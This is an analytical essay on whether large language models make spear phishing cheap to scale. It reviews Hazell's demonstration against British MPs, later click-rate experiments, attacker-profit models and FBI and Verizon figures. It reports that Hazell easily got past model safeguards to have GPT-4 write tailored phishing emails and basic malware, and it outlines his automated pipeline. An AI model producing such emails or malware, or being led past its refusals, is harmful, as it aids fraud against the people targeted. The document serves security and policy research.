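# Hazell's argument that large language models make spear phishing cheap to scale

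## What did Hazell do, and what did he argue?

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker sends messages that pose as coming from a trusted party, such as a bank, an employer or a colleague, to get the recipient to reveal information, open a harmful file or send money. In most phishing, the attacker sends the same text to thousands of people and relies on the few who respond. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, using details such as the person's job or interests. This takes reconnaissance (gathering information about the target beforehand) and careful writing, and until recently a person had to do most of both.

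A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write and answer in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, runs on one. In May 2023 Julian Hazell, then a master's student at the University of Oxford and a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that LLMs had made spear phishing cheap enough to run on a mass scale. He based his case on a demonstration in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Hazell, 2023), where he used OpenAI's models to write personalised phishing emails for more than 600 British Members of Parliament (MPs), at a cost he put at a fraction of a cent each.

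Successful spear phishing can do a lot of damage. Hazell points to the 2014 breach at Sony, where hackers affiliated with the North Korean government spear phished executives and caused an estimated $70 million to $100 million in losses. He also cites the Russian hackers who used phishing to get into the private email account of the chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Those targets justified hours of an attacker's time. Hazell was concerned that LLMs would make it worthwhile to spear phish far less valuable targets in the same way.

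### The 2018 forecast and the SNAP_R experiment

The concern predates ChatGPT. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described attackers' trade-off between scale and effectiveness. Spear phishing works better per message than generic phishing, but advanced spear phishing needs skilled labour for each target, so attackers cannot do it en masse. Generic phishing has very low success rates and is profitable because attackers send so many messages.

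Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease this trade-off. They called an AI system "efficient" if, once trained, it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if adding computing power or copies lets it do the task many more times. If software with both properties took over some of the research and writing, more people could take up spear phishing, including people who do not speak their target's language. Existing attackers could carry out more attacks and be less selective about their targets. They called this "mass spear phishing". They were making a forecast, and knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time.

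They could, however, point to a 2016 experiment by Seymour and Tully. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* presented SNAP_R, a program that wrote tweets aimed at particular Twitter users. It selected people who looked valuable or likely to respond, took a topic from their past posts and used a small neural network to write a short message with a link. In the experiment, the links led harmlessly to Google.

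*Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018) reports the two researchers' results. In one test, SNAP_R sent 90 posts, and the researchers estimated a click rate (the share of recipients who click the link) of 30% to 66%. The range is wide because automated crawlers also follow links, and the researchers could not always tell crawlers from people. In another test, the program and a human competitor each had two hours. SNAP_R reached 819 targets and drew at most 275 clicks. The human, who used pre-written messages, reached 129 targets and drew at most 49 clicks.

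Seymour and Tully wrote that their tool, SNAP_R, outperformed humans. It got more clicks in total, but the human had a slightly higher click rate per message, at 38% against 34%. The tool's advantage was reach, which Hazell later claimed for LLMs too. He described the SNAP_R results as modest and likely unscalable, and noted that building the program had taken considerable expertise. He argued that by 2023 widely available LLMs had removed that obstacle.

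### The emails to MPs

Hazell divides an attack into collecting information about targets, contacting them, and compromising their computers or accounts. To collect information, he had GPT-4 write a short program that gathered the Wikipedia page of every MP elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 condensed the pages into biographies. A model then used each biography and general instructions to write a personalised email. For the last stage, GPT-4 produced basic malware of the sort such an email might carry. Hazell easily bypassed the model-level safeguards, the training or filtering that makes a model refuse harmful requests. He had no formal background in cybersecurity, and he completed the main steps, including generating hundreds of emails, in a few hours.

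Hazell also compared the emails that different models wrote to target an MP. GPT-3, the oldest model, produced a generic email that could have gone to any MP. GPT-3.5 referred to the MP's constituency and policy interests but was still vague. GPT-4 mentioned the MP's earlier career and family background and appealed to the values of the MP's party. Hazell concedes that parts of the emails read as exaggerated or contrived, but he was struck by how much the models had improved in about a year.

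Besides OpenAI's models, Hazell tried a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. From what he calls a superficial look, he judged its email about as good as GPT-3.5's. But its output was erratic, with some attempts fairly convincing, some poor and some unrelated to the task.

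All of these judgements are Hazell's own, and he illustrates them with a single email per model. He did not ask independent readers to rate the emails, nor did he compare them with emails written by human attackers. It seems safe to accept that GPT-4 wrote a more personal email than GPT-3, but nobody can tell from reading the emails whether the extra detail would make an MP more likely to open an attachment.

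### What the emails cost

In an appendix, Hazell lists the cost and approximate writing time of one sample email from each of five models, two of which were made by Anthropic.

| Model | Cost per email | Time to write |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | under $0.01 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | under $0.01 | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4 | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| Claude Instant | under $0.01 | 3 seconds |
| Claude-v1 | $0.01 | 7 seconds |

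The samples had different targets and instructions, so this is not a controlled comparison. The paper estimates that an attacker using Claude could produce 1,000 spear phishing emails for $10 in under two hours. That time follows from the rate of seven seconds per email, which comes to an hour and 57 minutes. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives $20 and about 11 hours, if the attacker waits for each email to finish before requesting the next.

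Hazell is less careful in the abstract, where he names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and says that each email cost "only a fraction of a cent". That figure fits GPT-3.5 but not his GPT-4 sample, which cost two cents, and elsewhere in the paper he puts the more advanced models at "a few cents". The likely explanation is that he generated the MP emails with GPT-3.5 alone, at an average of 14 seconds each, as he says in a summary he wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in June 2023.

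OpenAI's prices at the time support this. *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* lists GPT-3.5 at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments a model processes. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) equates 1,000 tokens with about 750 words. At that rate, generating a 300-word email would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Processing a 2,000-word Wikipedia page to make the biography would cost around half a cent, bringing the total to less than one cent.

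The argument hardly depends on which figure is right. Six hundred emails at two cents each come to $12, and paying a person to research and write them by hand would cost far more. A bigger problem is that the figures cover only writing the emails. The marginal cost of an attack is the cost of attacking one more person once the campaign is set up, and Hazell did not estimate the cost of getting the message delivered or of making money from whoever falls for it.

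### From cheap emails to policy

The argument that Hazell builds on this demonstration runs roughly as follows:

1. Tailored messages fool more people than generic ones.
2. Tailoring used to cost effort, money and skill, so attackers kept it for the most valuable targets.
3. LLMs reduce the effort, the money and the skill.
4. Attackers can therefore afford to send tailored messages to many more people.
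5. Model-level safeguards are unlikely to prevent this, because a request for a phishing email looks much like a request for a marketing email.
6. Policy should therefore aim at controlling access to models and at using LLMs to defend email.

The demonstration mainly tests the claim that LLMs make tailoring cheaper and easier, and it supports that claim fairly convincingly. The models did the reading and writing, the work cost very little, and the person running it was new to the field. Hazell takes the claim that tailoring works from earlier research. He takes the idea that attackers who pay for each target have to be selective from Cormac Herley's 2010 paper on targeted attacks.

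Hazell infers that attackers will respond by targeting more people. As a sign that this was already happening, he cites a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" that the security company Darktrace observed among its customers between January and February 2023. (Social engineering means manipulating people, rather than machines, to get into a system.) He links the rise to the spread of ChatGPT. The timing fits, but one month's change among one company's customers is weak evidence, and timing can't establish whether an LLM wrote any of the messages.

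Hazell is pessimistic about model-level safeguards partly because he got past them so easily. He also has a reason that would hold even if they were harder to evade. A sales email and a spear phishing email may both address a named person, mention their interests and ask them to click on something. The sender's purpose makes one of them a crime, and the model can't reliably detect that purpose. Removing material from the training data has a similar problem, since it is unclear what a developer could take out that would make a model worse at writing phishing emails but not ordinary ones. Hazell expects such blunt measures to stifle legitimate use along with misuse, a problem that he and Anderljung had named the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

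Hazell does not expect any policy to stop phishing altogether, and he considers harm reduction a more realistic aim. One of his two proposals is structured access, in which a provider offers a model through a service it controls and can monitor, without releasing the model itself. The provider could then ban abusive users, help the police trace a text to the account that produced it, and have one model screen requests and pass the risky ones to a stronger model. Hazell admits that open-weight models weaken the scheme, but he thinks it is worthwhile as long as the best closed models stay clearly ahead. His own results cast a little doubt on this argument, since the open-weight model he tried came close to GPT-3.5, the model that apparently wrote the MP emails.

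The other proposal is to build LLMs into email filtering, the automatic checks on the sender, text, links and attachments of incoming mail. Such a system could flag a misspelt web address, or a message that does not sound like the colleague named as its sender. Anderljung and Hazell had given more emphasis to this kind of defence. They wrote that the most effective interventions against spear phishing may be those that limit the harm from messages already sent, and that a filter can stop a message without determining whether an AI wrote it.

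### What the study left unmeasured

Hazell does not report sending any of the emails, to MPs or to anyone else. Sending them to MPs without their consent would have been hard to defend, but the study therefore has no click rate and no figures for stolen passwords or money. Hazell tested how quickly and cheaply a model can produce plausible text, although his conclusion describes the work as "empirically testing the efficacy of using LLMs to spear phish". SNAP_R was crude, but it went further in testing efficacy because its makers counted clicks from real users.

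Hazell also did not run the emails through a spam filter or any other defence. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues discussed this omission in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

The choice of MPs also made the reconnaissance easy. Each had a Wikipedia page that gave their career, constituency and often family background. Most of the people whom cheap spear phishing is supposed to expose to attack have no such page, so an attacker would have to gather details about them from scattered, less reliable sources. An LLM may well be able to help with that too, but Hazell did not test it.

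Hazell later toned down some of his claims. Between the May and December 2023 versions, he changed the paper's title to *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, dropping the words "effectively scale". In May he had written that advanced LLMs could meaningfully improve criminals' efficiency in both reconnaissance and message writing. The later abstract claims only that they can assist with generating the emails. His findings at first "reveal[ed]" that the messages were realistic and "remarkably cost-effective", but in the later abstract they "provide some evidence" that the messages are realistic and cost-effective. He kept the claim that each email costs a fraction of a cent to generate with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

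## Do personalised emails written by AI fool more people?

Hazell did not send any of his emails, so he could not say whether personalisation by an LLM fools more people. Two research groups have since sent LLM-personalised emails to real people and counted the clicks. In both experiments, people clicked personalised emails much more often than generic ones, but the groups reached different conclusions about whether an LLM personalises emails as effectively as a skilled person.

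### A test on 7,700 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran by far the larger of the two experiments, which they describe in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff simulated phishing emails as training. They presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

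Hazell's targets all had a Wikipedia page. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses, searched the web for each one, and found public information on 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees. LLMs condensed the search results into a profile of each person, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. The researchers used only open-weight models that they could run on their own hardware, which were weaker than the best commercial models.

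The 3,731 employees without public information received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice based on the university's earlier training or a staff survey invitation written by an LLM. Of the 4,010 employees with public information, 3,310 received an email that an LLM had personalised. The researchers randomly picked 600 others to receive the generic emails and 100 to receive emails that a senior researcher with phishing expertise personalised by hand. That researcher worked from the same kind of information as the models and spent seven minutes on each person.

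| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate (of delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by an LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for LLM-personalised emails, but that is a share of emails sent, while their other rates are shares of emails delivered. They also report that personalisation raised the click rate 2.74-fold, but they compared all personalised emails (10.8%), including hand-written ones, with all generic emails (3.9%). For the LLM's emails alone, the ratio is about 2.6.

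Even 2.6 is probably too high. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked on those emails less often than people who did (3.6% against 5.9%). More of the emails sent to them also failed to arrive, so perhaps more of their accounts were out of use. The fairer comparison is among the 4,010 people with public information, because the researchers randomly assigned them to receive either personalised or generic emails. Of these people, 10.4% clicked the LLM's personalised emails and 5.9% clicked the generic ones, which makes personalisation about 1.8 times as effective. The generic emails got only 32 clicks in this group, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5.

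The gain also depended on how much the models had to work with, and in an unexpected direction.

| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by an LLM | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| High | 6.3% | 5.5% |

For the people with the most information online, personalisation hardly helped. Czybik and colleagues think that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing them and drifting off topic until few concrete details were left. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the differences are small. The typical email to this group reused 17% of the words in the profile, against 18% in the other groups, which doesn't look like enough to halve the click rate. Another possible explanation is that the models mostly wrote about conferences and collaborations, and people with long public records, such as professors, may get so many of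 these invitations and requests that they ignore them. Either way, the result is awkward for Hazell's choice of MPs, who have far more written about them than most people do.

The emails were cheap, at about $0.03 each by Czybik and colleagues' estimate. They divided roughly $120 ($20 for web searches and $100 for some 50 hours on a rented graphics processor) by 4,010 emails. They also mention a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who were sent one, which would come to 4.5 cents each, and they don't explain the difference. The $120 figure is the better one to use because they break it down. At three cents an email, each click cost about 30 cents, while the researcher who wrote by hand spent about half an hour per click.

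That researcher was still far more persuasive than the models. Only 99 emails were delivered, so the 95% confidence interval around the 24.2% click rate runs from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the LLM's rate. The same researcher wrote all the emails, though, and another expert might have done better or worse.

### A smaller test with stronger models

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, published their experiment in February 2026, although the models they used date from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o gathered information about each target and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The researchers randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups of about 25:

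- 12% clicked a control email adapted from ordinary spam.
- 54% clicked an email written by human experts.
- 54% clicked emails that the AI researched and wrote by itself.
- 56% clicked AI emails that people had checked and, where they saw a need, edited.

The AI's emails had the same click rate as the experts' in this study, and human editing made little difference. (The editors changed the text of about half the emails, mostly by a word or two.) But the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%, and the control email's from about 4% to 29%. The control email clearly did worse than the others. The tie between the AI and the experts is much less informative, since the AI's true click rate could be more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts'.

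The volunteers were also unusually easy targets. They had signed up through flyers and university mailing lists for a $5 gift card or donation, and they expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". They had also told the researchers their affiliation and main field of work, which made it easier for the AI to find the right person online. It built an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases and profiled the wrong person in 4%. The staff in Braunschweig had provided no such details. They had also received training material and a warning about the phishing exercise a week before the first emails went out, so it isn't surprising that far fewer of them clicked.

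The experts and the AI also had different tasks. The AI wrote a separate email to each person and could mention their projects and interests. The experts wrote one email about a cross-disciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in their group. Heiding and colleagues call this email "semi-personalized" because it was designed to appeal to students and researchers in general. A formatting mistake also made the link much longer than intended in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as designed. The difference may be due to chance, but the human benchmark is based on very few people.

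### How much of the effect is personalisation?

If one email to a whole group did as well as 26 individual ones, the personal details may not matter most. The control email in Heiding and colleagues' experiment was less personal than the experts' email, but it also offered a workshop that people had to pay for, while the experts offered a place on a research project and used established persuasion techniques. Some of the jump from 12% to 54% must come from the better offer and writing. But the volunteers' explanations suggest that personal details did help. About 40% of those in the two AI groups who explained their reaction said that personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

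Czybik and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of the same problem. Their personalised emails were mostly about academic events and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a staff survey, so the subject changed along with the degree of personalisation. Subject and audience can affect click rates by themselves. In 2024, the same university sent out two generic password emails as training, and the click rate was 5.3% for the one sent to academic staff and 7.0% for the one sent to other employees. The 7.0% is higher than the click rate for the LLM's emails to the people with the most information online.

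Still, the randomised comparison in Braunschweig is good evidence that LLM-personalised emails, taken as a whole, fool more people than the generic emails a university might otherwise receive. It doesn't isolate the effect of the personal details. That may not matter much to an attacker, since the LLM also chooses a subject that suits the recipient.

### Can an LLM match a human attacker?

The two experiments seem to disagree, since the human expert got more than twice the LLM's click rate in Braunschweig, while Heiding and colleagues found a tie. Differences in design could explain most of this. Czybik and colleagues compared fairly weak models with an expert who tailored every email, whereas Heiding and colleagues compared much stronger models with a single email that experts wrote for everyone. In a small side trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced better profiles than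 their own models did, and they regard their click rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. That seems right with respect to the models, but it doesn't show how much of the gap a better model would close.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) at Brigham Young University in Utah compared messages that GPT-4 and novice human writers tailored to the same people. Their study, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, used text messages instead of email, and its final version was published in August 2026. They asked 25 volunteers for details such as their job and hobbies. GPT-4 and a pool of 99 students then wrote texts based on those details, and each student had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. Each volunteer received 12 printed messages, six from each source, ranked them by how likely they would be to click, and marked the point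 in the ranking above which they would click.

The volunteers said they would click 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in the students' favour to 16 in GPT-4's, so the study doesn't establish that either was better. GPT-4's messages were 41% longer on average, and the difference in stated click rates shrank when the researchers accounted for length and topic. The study had no generic messages for comparison and didn't measure actual clicks.

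The study is more informative about which details work. The volunteers would have clicked 38% of the messages about their job, but only 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. Seventeen of the 25 said that irrelevant, inaccurate or vague details had made some messages look suspicious, and a few noticed a supposed colleague who did not exist. An attacker who automates the research will make some mistakes of this kind, and nobody is likely to check for them when there are thousands of targets.

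The press made the result sound firmer than it was. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* gives the two click rates without mentioning the uncertainty, and its headline suggests a trend that a test of one model can't show. The model wasn't new either, as the study began around three years earlier, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026). KSL also reports that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases, but in the paper, GPT-4 did better than the students with 12 of the 25 volunteers and tied with six, which is 72%. Counted the same way, the students matched or outperformed GPT-4 with 13 volunteers, or 52%.

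Repeated tests by Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, provide some evidence that AI-written spear phishing is becoming more effective. SecurityWeek reports that the AI was 31% less effective than Hoxhunt's own experts in 2023, measured by clicks, and 24% more effective by March 2025. Human writers also did better in a 2023 test by IBM, by 14% to 11%. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in alarming results, so its exact numbers deserve some caution. But the direction is plausible given how much LLMs improved over those two years, and they have improved a great deal since.

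### What does a click show?

In both email experiments, the link led to a harmless page with information about the study. A click therefore shows that the recipient found the email convincing or interesting enough to follow the link, but not that they would have typed in a password, opened a harmful file or sent money. The university in Braunschweig also let the emails past its spam filter, so the click rates there apply to messages that reach an inbox.

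Companies that run simulated phishing attacks have some data on what happens after people click. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025) gives a click rate of 5.42% and a password submission rate of 1.99%, so a little over a third as many people submitted a password as clicked. The data cover 14 million recipients, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). The security consultancy NCC Group found that its own campaigns captured about half as many passwords as clicks, though only about a third as many in some sectors.

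Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. Its main lesson is that organisations should measure leaked passwords and reports of suspicious emails as well as clicks. The analysis seems to use the same data as Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), which covers 123,692 users at small and medium-sized organisations. The first time these users received a simulated attack, more of them reported it than clicked, but 1.57% gave away their login details, which would be about eight people in an organisation of 500.

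These ratios probably vary with the kind of email, so they may not support the conclusion that 3% to 5% of staff in the Braunschweig results would have given an LLM their password. Someone who clicks on a password-reset notice already expects to enter a password, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation may just be curious and may well stop if the page asks for one. Curiosity was the strongest motive among the few recipients of the LLM's personalised emails who answered a survey. If curious people do tend to stop at that point, the click rates overstate the advantage of personalised emails. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for how often a click on a phishing link makes money, so they used conversion rates from online marketing in their profit estimates.

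On the other hand, an attacker may need only one victim to get into an organisation. Suppose that each recipient decides independently and that the click rates among Braunschweig staff with public information apply. For a 95% chance of at least one click, an attacker would need to send about 50 generic emails, 28 personalised by an LLM or 11 personalised by an expert. Sending 28 emails instead of 50 saves a trivial amount of money, but it may matter more that the organisation has fewer chances to notice the attack. In Fortra's data 10.5% of recipients reported the simulated email, and at that rate 50 emails would produce about five reports and 28 about three. People might report a well-personalised email even less often, but neither experiment measured this, and the Braunschweig staff had instructions simply to delete anything suspicious.

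## Does cheaper personalisation lead to more targeted attacks?

Attackers will personalise more emails only if the extra clicks earn them more than the personalisation costs. Hazell expects them to do so now that LLMs have cut that cost, and he relies on an economic argument by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, tried to explain why most internet users escape harm even when they neglect basic security. He distinguished scalable attacks from non-scalable ones. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly depends on the number of targets. A non-scalable attack requires effort for each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

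Herley compared mass spam with targeted attacks using a spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, someone who spent the same amount on targeted attacks, at an hour of minimum-wage work per person, would reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. Better persuasion can't make up for that difference, because in an experiment that Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled only 4.5 times as many recipients as generic ones (72% compared with 16%).

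A targeted attacker therefore has to be able to identify people who are worth far more than average. Herley argues that wealth and fame are concentrated and visible enough for this to work, but that most people are not worth any individual effort. eWeek's *Spear Phishing More Profitable Than Mass Spam for Cyber-Criminals* reports a comparison by the network company Cisco. A mass campaign of a million emails might take $2,000 from each of eight victims, or 1.6 cents per email, while a targeted campaign of 1,000 emails might take $80,000 from each of two victims, or $160 per email.

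Herley and Dinei Florêncio gave a more everyday example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

With LLMs, $2,800 would pay for about 93,000 targets instead of 386, at the three cents per email that Czybik and colleagues estimated, including the research. But three cents is still expensive for spam. Each email in Herley's example earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so even a 4.5-fold improvement would not come close to covering the cost. In Cisco's mass campaign, personalisation that raised earnings 2.6-fold would bring in about two and a half cents more per email, just less than it cost. LLMs can make many more people worth targeting without making it worthwhile to personalise every spam email.

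### How much does a click have to be worth?

Personalising an email pays when

(p_s − p_g) × v > c

where p_s and p_g are the click rates of personalised and generic emails, v is what the attacker can expect to earn from a click, and c is the extra cost per email. The table below is an illustration, not an estimate of real profits. It uses the click rates that Czybik and colleagues reported (3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for the LLM's and 24.2% for the human expert's), their three cents per LLM email, and an assumed $10 of labour for each email that a person writes.

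| Choice | Extra clicks per 100 emails | Extra cost per email | Pays if a click is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM instead of generic | 6.1 | $0.03 | $0.49 |
| Human instead of generic | 20.3 | $10.00 | $49 |
| Human instead of LLM | 14.2 | $9.97 | $70 |

Without an LLM, this attacker would send a generic email to anyone whose click was worth less than about $49. An LLM lowers that cut-off to 49 cents. Writing by hand still makes sense when a click is worth more than $70.

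The LLM's threshold stays low under most reasonable changes. It is 67 cents if the comparison includes only the staff with public information, and $3.75 if it includes only those with the most information online.

The human thresholds depend almost entirely on the assumed $10. At the average wages Heiding and colleagues use, the seven minutes the Braunschweig expert spent on each person would cost about $4 in the United States but only 26 cents worldwide. At 26 cents, a human writer would beat the LLM once a click was worth about $1.60. Few people who work for $2.25 an hour can write like a senior researcher with phishing expertise, but an attacker who can hire someone who does has much less to gain from an LLM.

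The formula also assumes that a click is worth the same from either kind of email, which may be wrong if people click personalised emails mostly out of curiosity. If a click on a personalised email were worth less than 39% of a click on a generic one, personalising would lose money however valuable the target.

### The costs that remain

Attackers still have to find addresses, get the mail delivered and turn access into money, whichever kind of email they choose. Heiding and colleagues estimate that replacing web domains once spam filters start to block them costs about one cent per email. Blocked emails also waste the money spent on writing them. If filters stopped nine in ten emails of each kind, the LLM's threshold in the example would rise from 49 cents to $4.90.

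Turning access into money is probably harder to automate. Thieves who steal bank logins often need "mules", people who pass the money on through their own accounts. Herley points out that if mules are scarce, a larger supply of stolen logins just makes each login less valuable. He and Florêncio had made the broader argument in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) that phishers compete for the same victims and so drive down each other's returns until the average phisher earns no more than they could elsewhere. If that is right, cheap personalisation may bring good profits to the first attackers who use it and much smaller ones once everybody does.

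Konradt, Schilling and Werners (2016) were similarly pessimistic in *Phishing*, where they simulated the risks that phishers face. Heiding and colleagues summarise their result as suggesting that phishing is generally so unprofitable that only very risk-seeking people take it up. Both analyses predate ChatGPT, and a large fall in costs could make a lot of difference to a business with such thin margins.

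Heiding and colleagues think that it does. They estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, on the following assumptions:

- A successful attack earns $136, a figure they take from industry estimates.
- Between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment, with a middle value of 2.35%, as in legitimate online marketing.
- An AI email takes one minute of a person's time and costs five cents. An expert's email takes 30 minutes and costs one cent.
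- The attacker could otherwise earn $34.55 an hour (the US average) or $2.25 (the global average).
- Building the AI tool takes 260 hours of skilled work, worth about $16,000.

A click is then worth between $0.82 and $10.74, enough to justify using an LLM in the worked example but not $10 of human labour. At the middle conversion rate and the global wage, the AI attacker makes a profit of $98 an hour and the human expert makes $1.20. The AI attacker needs 9,878 targets to recover the cost of building the tool, or 45,860 at the lowest conversion rate.

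The comparison understates how profitable human experts could be. The hourly profits assume that the expert spends half an hour on every recipient, but in the experiment the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. Half an hour spread over a thousand recipients is about two seconds each, and an email with the same 54% click rate would then be at least as profitable as the AI's. The calculation also allows 15 minutes per recipient for generic spam, so it doesn't really cover mass phishing. An attacker couldn't reuse one email forever, since filters can learn to recognise it and it only suits a certain audience. Even so, much of the AI's estimated advantage comes from counting the experts' writing time again for every recipient.

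The profit estimate also depends on the 54% click rate, which comes from volunteers who were expecting marketing emails. With the 10% click rate from Braunschweig and the lowest conversion rate, the AI attacker would earn about $1.90 an hour, less than the global average wage. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. AI very likely makes individually tailored phishing more profitable, but the figure of 50 deserves little weight.

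### Are criminals using LLMs this way?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that criminals are using generative AI to choose targets, get into systems and write malware. The median attacker used or researched AI help with 15 techniques. According to the email security company Mimecast's summary of the full report, phishing was the largest category of AI-assisted methods of getting in, at 44%.

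Mimecast also writes that the volume of AI-assisted text in malicious emails has doubled compared with previous years. A doubling is hard to interpret without knowing the starting level. It also doesn't show that the emails are personalised, since an attacker may use an LLM just to translate a generic message or fix its grammar. That may not help much where human-written emails are already good, because the LLM's generic email did no better than the human one in Braunschweig.

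Hazell's prediction is about the share of phishing that is targeted, and the available figures say little about how it has changed. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by the security company Barracuda Networks that put spear phishing at only 0.1% of phishing emails, which is what Herley's argument would lead one to expect when targeting is expensive. A sharp rise from that level would be good evidence for Hazell. (The same study links spear phishing to 66% of data breaches, which is hard to reconcile with Verizon's much lower figure for phishing of every kind.)

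Phishing was involved in 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data, the same share as the year before. The data cover more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, when capable LLMs were cheap and widely available. Attacks on software vulnerabilities grew instead, and attackers got in through them in 31% of breaches. The number of phishing attacks could have grown even though their share stayed the same, and Verizon's total depends partly on which organisations contribute data. The data also include only successful attacks, so they can't show whether attackers are trying more often. But if LLMs had made phishing much more successful relative to other kinds of attack, phishing's share should have risen.

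### What the FBI's figures show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that victims and others submit to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Two especially relevant categories are phishing and spoofing, which includes texts and phone calls as well as emails, and business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate business communications to get someone to transfer money. Business email compromise often involves some research on the victim.

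| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Phishing loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Business email compromise complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Business email compromise loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

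Phishing complaints fell by 36% in two years while losses rose more than elevenfold. Neither trend is good evidence of whether AI has made phishing more dangerous, and neither fits Hazell's mechanism particularly well. If attackers were moving on to less valuable targets, there should be more victims and a smaller average loss. Business email compromise did change in that direction, with 15% more complaints than in 2023 and a 10% smaller average loss, but these changes are modest and could have many causes.

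The phishing figures also seem to reflect changes in who complains. Complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total complaints fell by more than a third. This nearly 17-fold rise looks more like a change in reporting, or in how many people give their age, than a change in targeting, though criminals may well be targeting older people more often.

The FBI also labelled 803 phishing complaints for 2025 (0.4%) as AI-related, with losses of $10.3 million, and 135 complaints of business email compromise (0.5%), with losses of $30.3 million. These numbers don't measure how often criminals use AI, because the label only means that the complaint refers to it. Most people who receive a well-written email can't tell whether an LLM wrote it, and a complaint about a fake "AI trading" product would presumably get the label even if the criminals used no AI.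 There are no earlier figures to compare with.

Better labelling would solve only part of the problem. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent transfer may appear only under business email compromise. The categories don't separate tailored messages from generic ones, and a complaint may be about a failed attempt. People also have to notice an attack before they can report it. If LLMs made phishing emails more convincing, complaints about failed attempts could fall while losses rose, as happened between 2023 and 2025. Better filtering of the crudest emails could produce the same pattern.

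Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million lost in AI-related complaints. The FBI says these scammers often use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. This is close to the mass personalisation Hazell predicted, although it happens in long chats rather than single emails. Criminals running investment scams can also afford to give victims individual attention without AI. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost victims about $117,000 per complaint in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of them to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. When labour is that cheap and each victim loses that much, Herley's targeted attacker can go after ordinary savers as well as the very rich.

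## Should the defence sit with the model, its provider or the recipient's email system?

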